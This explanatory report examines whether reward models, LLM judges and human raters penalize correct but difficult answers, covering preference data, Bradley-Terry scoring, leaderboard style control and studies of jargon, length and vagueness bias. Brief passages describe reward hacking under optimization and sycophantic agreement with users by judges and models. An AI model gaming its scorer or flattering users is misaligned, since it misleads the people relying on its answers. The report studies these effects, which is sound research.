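# Do reward models penalize correct but difficult answers?

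## How answers are scored, and four things "difficult" can mean

A large language model (LLM) produces text piece by piece, using probabilities it has learned from a very large body of writing. Learning to continue text does not by itself make a model good at answering questions, so developers add a stage of training that grades its answers and makes highly graded ones more likely. The grade may come from a person, a reward model (a second model that predicts which answers people prefer and gives each a number), or an LLM judge (a general language model instructed to grade answers). This report calls all three "scorers". Companies also use scorers to choose which of several drafts a user sees and to rank models.

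Scorers can make mistakes, and some of those mistakes may be systematic. A correct answer that is technical, oddly worded, hard to verify or contrary to what most people think might get a lower grade than an answer that is easier to accept. Models trained on such grades would then produce more of the easier kind of answer. Whether this happens depends on the scorer and on the kind of difficulty.

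### How people compare answers

People mostly grade answers by comparing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain why in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Ideal answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone have no single correct version, but people can usually say which of two candidates they prefer. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same question and a label showing which one was preferred.

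One pair in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change and recommended checking recent sources. The rater chose Ramaphosa, presumably because Zuma had left office in 2018. But that answer was also longer and more careful, and the label does not show whether the rater chose it for its accuracy, length or caution.

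Ratings depend heavily on what raters are told to look for. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected about 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five raters independently judged each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. All raters could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model.

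The raters also graded each answer on five axes, including correctness and clarity. An answer could get top marks for clarity only if its train of thought was easy to follow. Another axis rated the language from words a small child could understand to prose that needs postgraduate training, and the guidelines do not call either end better. So a dense answer (one that is hard to read because of technical terms, compression or many steps) did not lose marks for its vocabulary alone, but it could lose marks for clarity. The overall helpfulness rating, which was supposed to drive the preference, took every axis into account.

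Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. This is a sensible way to clean the data, but it can remove the rating of a lone expert who spots an error the other raters missed.

Human comparisons remain noisy even with careful instructions. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, human raters agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. Individual raters are also inconsistent over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how assistants use stored information about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer in 68% of them, and in only 59% of those where the original preference had been slight.

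### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model extends these labels to answers that no person has graded. Engineers usually start from a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next piece of text, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, r. The link between that number and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

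P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 0.50. The chance rises to 0.73 if A is 1 point ahead and to 0.88 if A is 2 points ahead, and it falls to 0.27 if A is 1 point behind.

Training then adjusts the model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the usual penalty for each pair as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual winner. The penalty is 0.13 if the winner was 2 points ahead, 0.69 if the two answers were tied, and 1.31 if the winner was 1 point behind, so the largest corrections come from pairs the model got wrong.

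The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes no probability. It also doesn't take into account whether an answer is true. If raters picked a wrong answer, training raises its score just as it would for a right one. A reward model's accuracy is therefore its rate of agreement with the labels, which may come from people, a language model or both. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained ordinary reward models of several sizes at Meta. The smallest picked the labelled winner in 84% of unseen pairs, and the largest did so in 93.5%.

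A reward model can also fit its training data well but do worse on new material. Hong and colleagues call this over-optimization and test for it separately with new questions, with answers from models absent from the training data, and with both. An unusual answer is more likely to be of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data.

### How an LLM judge differs

An LLM judge gets its criteria from written instructions, which a developer can change quickly. The developer can also give it a marking scheme or a reference answer (a known correct answer), whereas a standard reward model receives only the question and the answer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of judging: scoring one answer alone, choosing between two, and ranking a longer list. The judge in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, either compares two answers and returns A, B or "tie", or scores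 each answer separately from 1 to 10.

The choice of format can matter a great deal. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Measured against the dataset's reference scores, picking the top-scored of four answers achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better raised the figure from 21% to 61%. So GPT-5 could tell many of these answers apart, even though its 0-to-100 scores didn't show it.

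Choosing between two answers has its own weaknesses. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists the known ones: judges are influenced by which answer comes first, and they favor longer answers and their own writing. Agreement between judges is only weak evidence that they avoid these biases. In *TaP*, the language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate, but models with similar training could easily share the same biases.

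### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained (the policy) writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that changes too much may produce answers that the reward model badly overrates. Some developers replace the human labels with an LLM judge's. For mathematics and code, developers can often skip preferences and use a program to check the result. An answer's readability doesn't affect this check, but the method works only where a program can determine correctness. As Liu and colleagues note, it also doesn't measure helpfulness or tone.

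Reward hacking happens when training raises the score but does not improve, or even lowers, the quality that the score stands for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This matters for difficult answers because optimization magnifies small biases in the scorer. A slight bonus for a confident tone hardly matters when a scorer grades a few ordinary answers, but it matters much more when training searches millions of possible answers for the highest score.

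Best-of-n selection applies the same pressure without training. The policy writes n answers to one question, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Generating more answers raises the chance of getting a good one, but also of getting one that the scorer overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the effect with a small policy of 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a more difficult set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

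In one example from Yu and colleagues, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 to a question about three people's laundry went through four numbered steps but was wrong, because the third step took half of David's load instead of half of Sarah's. In another, a short, correct answer to a question about cages of rodents ranked 976th out of 1,000, even though it was in the required format. Its raw score was higher than the laundry answer's (0.31 against 0.15), but scores are comparable only between answers to the same question. Yu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a tendency to reward wordiness, so the cases show that such misrankings occur but not how often.

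Leaderboards use comparisons to grade whole models. On the public site Arena, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before seeing their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which rates each model the way a reward model scores each answer. The site's released ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, includes an extension that adjusts the ratings for style. In the week to 22 November 2026, the two leaders, both from Google, had 1527 and 1520 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. On the usual chess scale, a 7-point lead means winning about 51% of votes. IT之家 cautions that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not absolute ability.

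### Four meanings of "difficult"

An accessible answer is one that its intended reader can follow with little effort. For the question "Why is it warmer in London in July than in January?", an accessible answer might be "The Earth's axis is tilted, so in July London gets a higher Sun and longer days." The answers below are also correct, but each is difficult in only one sense.

| Sense of "difficult" | Sample answer | What stays easy |
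|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | "Solar declination is near +21° in mid-July and −21° in mid-January; the smaller noon zenith angle and longer photoperiod raise daily insolation." | The terms and the explanation are standard, and an astronomer can confirm them at a glance. |
| Unfamiliar in wording | "July's Sun goes up steep over London and comes down late; January's barely clears the chimneys before it is gone." | The words are short, and anyone can confirm the claim from a window. |
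| Hard for the scorer to check | "The Sun is higher and the days are longer. Leaving out clouds and air, a field near London gets about six times as much sunlight on the longest day as on the shortest." | The prose is plain and the explanation is the accepted one. |
| At odds with common belief | "The tilt of the Earth's axis. It is not distance: the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July." | The wording is simple, and any almanac gives the date. |

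Reading difficulty depends on the reader, and someone who works with the terms in the declination answer would read it easily. Unfamiliar wording means low typicality, where typicality is the probability a language model assigns to a text. A typical text can still be hard to read. The declination answer uses stock phrases, so a language model may well assign it a higher probability than the line about chimneys, though most people would find the declination answer much harder to read.

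Checkability, or how well a given scorer can tell whether an answer is correct, has little to do with either. If "six times" were changed to "three times", the sentence would be just as easy to read but false, and finding the error would take some trigonometry or a table of figures. A scorer with a reference answer would catch it at once. An LLM judge without one might parse every word of the declination answer and still be unable to tell whether the factor of six is right. The common-belief sense of "difficult" also covers unusual methods, because a correct calculation that uses one can look wrong to a scorer even when its result is what everyone expects.

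Answers to hard research questions are often difficult in several of these ways at once, which makes it easy to confuse the causes of a penalty. An experiment that shows a penalty for improbable wording does not by itself show one for technical vocabulary.

### Two ways for a correct answer to lose

Suppose the scorer ranks the declination answer below the accessible one about tilt and longer days. Both are correct. That ranking is right if a twelve-year-old asked, and easy to defend even if an adult did. But if the scorer ranks the declination answer below "Because the Earth is closer to the Sun in July," it has made an error no matter who asked, because that answer is false, even though it is accessible and many people believe it.

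The same leaning toward accessible answers can produce both results. A simplified reward model might add 2 points for being accessible and 1 point for being correct. An accessible correct answer then beats a dense correct one by 2 points, a predicted preference of 0.88, and an accessible wrong answer beats the dense correct one by 1 point, or 0.73. If correctness instead adds 3 points, the preference for the accessible correct answer stays at 0.88, because both answers are correct, but the preference for the wrong answer drops to 0.27. Best-of-n selection always picks the highest score, so between the accessible wrong answer and the dense correct one, it would always pick the wrong answer under the first scoring and never under the second.

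Raters can cause this problem without making any mistakes. When a rater prefers the plainer of two correct answers, the label doesn't record why. A reward model trained on thousands of such labels may learn to value plainness itself, and then apply that preference to a question where the plain answer is false. Comparing dense and accessible answers that are all correct shows how much weight a scorer gives to accessibility. Testing whether that weight is enough to make it prefer a wrong answer requires pairs where the accessible answer is wrong and the dense one is correct.

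## What human raters reward when reading is easier than checking

A rater can tell within seconds whether an answer reads smoothly, but checking whether it is true may take ten minutes of searching or require training the rater doesn't have. Psychologists studied how people judge text they can't easily check long before language models existed. They found that text that is easy to read seems truer and makes its author look more intelligent. But they also found that educated audiences have admired material that was impossible to understand because it made no sense.

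### Why easy text seems truer

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colors that stood out clearly and others in colors that were harder to read. People judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder ones true about as often as chance. A common explanation is that easily read statements feel familiar, and people treat familiarity as a sign of truth.

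In his 2006 paper *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Daniel Oppenheimer replaced words in graduate admissions essays with longer synonyms, and readers became less willing to admit the applicants. Readers rated the author of a passage by Descartes as more intelligent when they read the plainer of two translations. Readers also rated an author as less intelligent when the same text was in a hard-to-read font.

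In Oppenheimer's last experiment, the text was hard to read because the printer had apparently run low on toner, and readers rated the author as more intelligent, not less. They seem to have noticed that the difficulty wasn't the author's fault and overcorrected. So the penalty depends partly on whether readers blame the author. Oppenheimer also studied only needless complexity, so these experiments don't show that readers would penalize a technical term with no plain equivalent.

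Easy text can affect both what people believe and how much they check. In *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and colleagues gave people without specialist training science texts that were either easy or hard to understand. Readers of the easy texts agreed more with the claims and were more inclined to rely on their own judgment of them, a pattern called the easiness effect. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Scharrer, Bromme and other colleagues found the same effect with real articles. People agreed more with popular articles than with articles for experts, and felt more confident in their judgments. Telling them that the science was controversial did not remove the effect. An accessible wrong answer therefore seems more plausible to a rater and gives the rater less reason to look anything up.

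### When obscurity impresses

The best-known evidence on the other side is *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), for which Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" on mathematical game theory in the education of physicians. They coached him to use invented words, contradictions and conclusions that did not follow, and to deliver them with warmth and jokes. The 55 psychiatrists, educators and other professionals who saw the lecture live or on tape rated it mostly favorably. However, no comparison group heard him give a clear lecture, so his charm and invented credentials may have raised his ratings more than his obscurity did.

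Kimmo Eriksson ran a cleaner test in *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012). Two hundred people with postgraduate degrees read the abstracts of two real papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, and rated the quality of the research. To one abstract, Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper with an equation that meant nothing there. The abstract with the equation tended to get the higher rating, but not from people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

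These results fit with Oppenheimer's if ratings depend on how much the difficult part interferes with reading the rest. Long synonyms slowed down every sentence of his essays, while Eriksson's readers could skip the equation and still follow the rest of the abstract. It probably also matters whom readers blame for the difficulty. A fancy word with an obvious plain substitute looks like the writer's failing, but a reader who can't follow an equation may suspect a gap in their own education. Readers who know the subject can check the equation instead of guessing.

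No single experiment here tested this account. It predicts that when raters see two answers side by side, as they often do, a plain answer can make a dense one look needlessly difficult. A rater who sees only the dense answer may attribute the difficulty to the topic. The account also predicts that raters will rate highest an answer that is easy to read and has a few signs of expertise.

### What crowdworkers miss

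Many studies measure which model answers raters prefer, but far fewer also have someone check the answers carefully. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early study that did both. Its models are now several generations old, but its raters were ordinary crowdworkers, like those many preference datasets still rely on.

In the first experiment, one group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, which also shows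 in how well the crowdworkers marking errors agreed with one another: 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

The crowdworkers' general impression of a text also affected how they judged its facts. Some texts answered a different question, to test whether raters were paying attention. Raters correctly gave these texts low overall scores more than 97% of the time, but they also marked them as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the question.

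In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write in different styles, then checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style the model was told to use | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
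| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short words, as if to a child | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed most errors in every style except the cautious one, and confidence made the problem much worse. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate when answers were cautious, but at less than a tenth of that rate when answers were authoritative. They could use Google and Wikipedia, but the pay figures imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, including the whole list of error types.

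Vocabulary mattered less. Crowdworkers reported errors at about the same rate in simple and technical answers. The researchers found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the technical ones, but these percentages are consistent with samples of about 60 answers per style, so the difference would be only about four answers.

Technical and authoritative answers scored slightly higher than average overall, while cautious answers scored worst. Across all the answers, overall quality correlated at 0.68 with how assertive raters thought the answer was and at 0.53 with how complex they thought its language was. The overall scores therefore also don't support the idea that raters want the simplest text. The correlations don't establish causation, since raters may describe an answer as assertive because they already think it is good. Adults may also dislike being addressed like children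 for reasons unrelated to short words.

Raters can't penalize an error they never read. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Three hundred people each compared ten pairs of answers. They disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers, even though the answers averaged only about 140 words and the study had left out the longest items. In 54% of comparisons, they reread something, most often the answer they ended up choosing. Raters who reread agreed with one another more.

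Even raters who read closely can choose the worse answer. In one example from de Langis and colleagues, a user asked for interesting flavorings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other said that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The mouse record shows that a rater lingered over the weapon remark and then chose that answer.

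### Where experts and lay readers part ways

*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared articles by professional fact-checkers with articles by language models about the same false claims. Ninety-nine American readers each judged five pairs without knowing that a model had written half of the articles. The researchers chose pairs of similar length, averaging 351 words for the professionals' articles and 334 for the models'.

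Readers found the model's article clearer in 62% of the 495 comparisons, and the figures for completeness and persuasiveness were almost the same. On completeness, they favored the professional's article in about 30% of comparisons and had no preference in the rest. But the models' articles scored lower on measures that the researchers took from theories of health communication, including use of evidence, expressions of certainty, and appeals to fairness and authority.

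Those scores don't show that readers chose the worse articles, because software calculated them and no panel of experts compared the pairs. Some of the measures are also debatable. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an article that appeals less to tradition or conformity may just be more neutral. They also did not check whether the articles were accurate. The readers' comments are more revealing. Readers liked articles that began with the main point, had a calm tone and cited reputable organizations. Some of those citations were wrong or made up, but they still made the articles look professional.

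Readers in the study described the models' language as more accessible than the professionals', even though standard readability formulas, which measure the lengths of words and sentences, rated the models' articles as harder to read. Within the pairs, a model's article did better on clarity when one of these formulas gave it an easier grade, so short words and sentences probably helped, but they mattered less than a clear structure.

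Specialists responded similarly in a pilot study reported in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026). Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, improve passages from research papers on language technology. The revised passages tended to have longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. Twenty experts in the field still rated them as more understandable and more exciting overall, although many also expressed negative views of language models. Miletić and Falk did not check whether the revised passages were still accurate.

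Lay readers can also miss something important in an answer that is easy to read. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post in its default manner, as a close friend and as a therapist. Raters with clinical training looked for "endorsement", meaning that the answer accepted the user's account of what had happened or who was in the wrong.

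A majority of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, but correctly recognized 86% of the cases where endorsement was absent. They also rated the friend and therapist versions as similarly helpful, although the friend version endorsed more and offered fewer other ways of seeing the situation. Many raters did not notice the agreement, though they may well like being agreed with. Two LLM judges using a detailed rubric agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters. The study covered only the first reply to each post and did not follow what happened to anyone afterward, so it does not show that users were harmed.

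### How leaderboards measure the pull of length and formatting

Public leaderboards have far more votes than any of these experiments, but no one has checked most of the answers for accuracy. Their operators can still estimate how much voters respond to presentation. The organization that started Arena explained its method, style control, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

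P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is each model's strength. The four z terms measure how far A exceeds B in length and in its number of headers, lists and bold passages. Each γ is the weight voters appear to give the corresponding feature. The software estimates the strengths and weights together, so a model that wins mainly by writing long answers gets less credit for those wins.

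Style control measures length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and divides the difference between two answers' lengths by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (20/60), but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (20/1,020). The software then rescales each feature so that their weights are comparable.

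Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling uses standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time between two equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them.

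A weight of this size can reorder a close ranking. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS points out that its data are observational and that explaining the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better. Style control would then treat some of that quality as style.

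Arena's *Sentiment Control* has since extended the method to include the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis of votes from April to July 2025, found that the style weights had been fairly stable over time, but they vary with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its ranking of search-based answers to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena corrected for both.

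Users of a rival leaderboard, 89% of whom had a college degree, strongly preferred longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its competitor won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. These raw figures also reflect other differences between models that tend to write long answers and models that tend to write short ones. Slower answers did better too, even after Scale AI accounted for length and formatting. Scale AI tentatively suggests that users take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought.

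Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 words, which takes several minutes to read. Voters often favor the longer answer, so they aren't simply choosing the one that takes the least effort. They may take length as evidence of thoroughness and skim the text, which headers and lists make easier. Such a bias can also spread from votes into training. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a significant preference for certain formats.

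### Ratings with no stable opinion behind them

All of this assumes that raters have preferences, even biased ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many raters may not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may give a very different answer months later. They call such answers non-attitudes. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer.

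Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings by the same person in existing datasets. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These are extreme cases, but when two PluriHarms requests had the same meaning, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

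When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of PluriHarms requests. The raters were judging harm rather than correctness. The more consistent raters judged the requests to be more harmful, by 13 points on average, so the inconsistency was not random noise that would cancel out.

This result calls for some care because excluding inconsistent raters may favor strict people as well as people with settled views. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look very consistent, since their ratings have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether excluding inconsistent raters produces better reward models. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other.

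Raters often can't tell which of two difficult technical answers is better. A rater who can't follow either of two proofs, for example, still has to choose one. If raters chose at random in these cases, their votes would cancel out over a large dataset, and the reward model would learn little from them. But if most of them rely on the same visible features, such as length or a confident tone, the reward model learns to favor those features.

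### Simple, impressive or fluent

The evidence best fits a preference for answers that are easy to read and look expert. Simple vocabulary doesn't seem to raise ratings much by itself, and the readers in two of these studies found text with longer words clearer. Signs of expertise help as long as they don't make the answer hard to follow. On this view, the astronomer's answer about solar declination might benefit from its technical terms if it opened with a plain sentence about the tilt of the Earth. It would be more likely to lose if the reader had to decode "zenith angle" and "photoperiod" to find out why July is warm.

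That prediction is still uncertain, because none of these rater studies varied only the technical terms in an answer or compared a correct, dense answer with a wrong, accessible one. They give good reason to think that ordinary raters overlook errors in smooth, confident text, but they don't show how often those raters would choose such text over a correct answer that is harder to read.

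## Do reward models prefer plain or technical language?

Reward models might score difficult answers lower simply because they use technical words. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of answers that made the same points, one in plain language and one in technical language. People usually chose the plain version, but reward models scored the technical one higher almost half the time. Reward models therefore seem to penalize technical vocabulary less than people do. Later work suggests that an answer's length affects their scores more than its vocabulary does.

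### Rewriting each answer twice

Technical answers in ordinary data tend to be different from plain ones in other ways too. They may be longer, more detailed, or written by a stronger model, so comparing their scores doesn't show which difference the scorer responds to. A counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one answer that differ mainly in a single feature, removes most of this confusion.

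For the jargon test, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 one-sentence questions that people had asked on Arena. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question and then rewrote its answer with specialist terms, as if for a technically proficient audience. Next, it rewrote the jargon version in simple language for non-experts. The scorers compared only the two rewrites. The researchers added the second rewrite because a language model tends to change other things, such as tone or rhythm, whenever it rewrites a text. If both versions are rewrites, those side effects should largely cancel out.

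One sample pair is about the health benefits of exercise. The plain version is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the jargon version, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". The two versions make nearly the same claim, though "adipocyte lipolysis" means the breakdown of fat, a mechanism missing from the plain version. Few people asking the question would need the jargon.

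Bharadwaj and colleagues made similar pairs for four other features: length, list formatting, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They gave the pairs to four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs, and to three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All seven models are now at least a generation old. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because these required knowledge of research on language technology.

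### How often the scorers chose jargon

The skew rate is the share of counterfactual pairs in which a scorer prefers the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers one version and most people prefer the other.

Suppose people choose the jargon version in 2 pairs out of 10 and a reward model chooses it in 5, so their skew rates are 20% and 50%. If the model's five choices include the two that people made, the model and people disagree on 3 pairs, and the miscalibration rate is 30%. If none of the choices overlap, they disagree on 7 pairs, and the rate is 70%. The skew rate measures how often the jargon version is chosen, and the miscalibration rate also depends on whether the model and people choose it in the same pairs.

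In the real jargon pairs, people chose the technical version in 19 of the 91 pairs with a clear majority (20.9%). The reward models chose it 47.5% of the time on average. With so few pairs, that is indistinguishable from an even split, although individual models could lean in opposite directions. The abstract's figure of a more than 60% preference for the exaggerated version covers all five features, not just jargon.

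The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. With skew rates of 47.5% and 20.9%, two unrelated sets of choices would differ on about 49% of pairs. The reward models' choices therefore gave little or no indication of which version people preferred.

People dislike jargon, yet Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave technical answers slightly higher scores than average. The most likely explanation is that jargon looks needless next to a plain version of the same text. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers.

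The vagueness result is worse for technical answers. Reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and they again disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. One question was how researchers had studied clarification questions, which a system asks when a request is ambiguous. Most human raters preferred an answer that discussed specific methods, such as training neural networks on ambiguous dialogues, while the model preferred one that had headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications" with little detail under each.

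In that example, the answer with more technical substance lost, although the other answer wasn't in plain language either. So a technical answer can lose because it is specific, even if its vocabulary doesn't count against it. But the vague answer also looked like a list, and in the separate formatting pairs, models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. Formatting may therefore explain part of the apparent preference for vagueness.

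The three LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, and less on jargon. They also chose the version that agreed more with the user in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

### A slight lean in the training labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these leanings in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%.

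A small preference for jargon in the labels can become a large one in a reward model's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.18 points. If a reward model learned to add exactly 0.18 points for jargon, the jargon version would always score higher than an otherwise identical answer. The skew rate would then be 100%, even though the labels were almost evenly split, because it counts only which answer scores higher and ignores the size of the lead.

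Something like this may have happened with list formatting, where the skew rate rose from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the models' choices. It didn't happen with jargon, where the models' skew rate was slightly below 50%. This may be because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with useful detail, so a reward model could learn to score the detail highly without favoring the jargon itself.

Averaged over the paper's five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. These averages support the idea that reward models can turn weak patterns in their data into strong preferences, but they don't describe jargon in particular. Jargon's skew rate of 47.5% suggests a correlation close to zero.

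### Length bias and the rule that more is better

Length bias is a tendency to score longer answers higher regardless of what the extra text adds. To test for it, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to lengthen answers and change nothing else. As a result, much of the added text was padding. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and reward models chose it in 60.1%.

Voters on Arena and SEAL Showdown also favored longer answers, but those answers usually contained more information. People seem to like the extra information and dislike padding. The reward models were less able to tell the two apart.

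Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined which lessons reward models carry over to new answers and which they only memorize. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is the difference between two probabilities:

counterfactual memorization = P(correct, if the pair was in the training data) − P(correct, if it was not)

Here "correct" means the reward model picks the answer the rater picked. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on 25 different subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other 5, so they could estimate both probabilities.

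Suppose a rater preferred a one-word reply to a full paragraph. Reward models trained on this pair might give the rater's choice a probability of 0.90, while models not trained on it give 0.30. The pair's counterfactual memorization would be the difference, 0.60. A value that high means the general rules a reward model learns from other pairs favor the reply the rater rejected, so the model gets this pair right only by memorizing it as an exception. A value near zero means training on the pair made little difference, either because the general rules already favored the rater's choice or because the models got the pair wrong even after training on it.

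Verhoeven and colleagues did this for PRISM and for a second dataset, Community Alignment, in which all the answers came from a single model. They then estimated how strongly features of the answers affected each probability. One group of features covered length and complexity, including word count, sentence count, sentence length and syllables per word. In PRISM, this group had an average influence of 0.36 on pairs the reward models were not trained on and 0.15 on pairs they were. In Community Alignment, the figures were 0.20 and 0.10.

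The reward models had learned to favor longer and more complex answers, and they relied on this rule most on new inputs. They had to memorize the cases where a rater's preference went against it. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest counterfactual memorization were typically ones where the rater had preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word.

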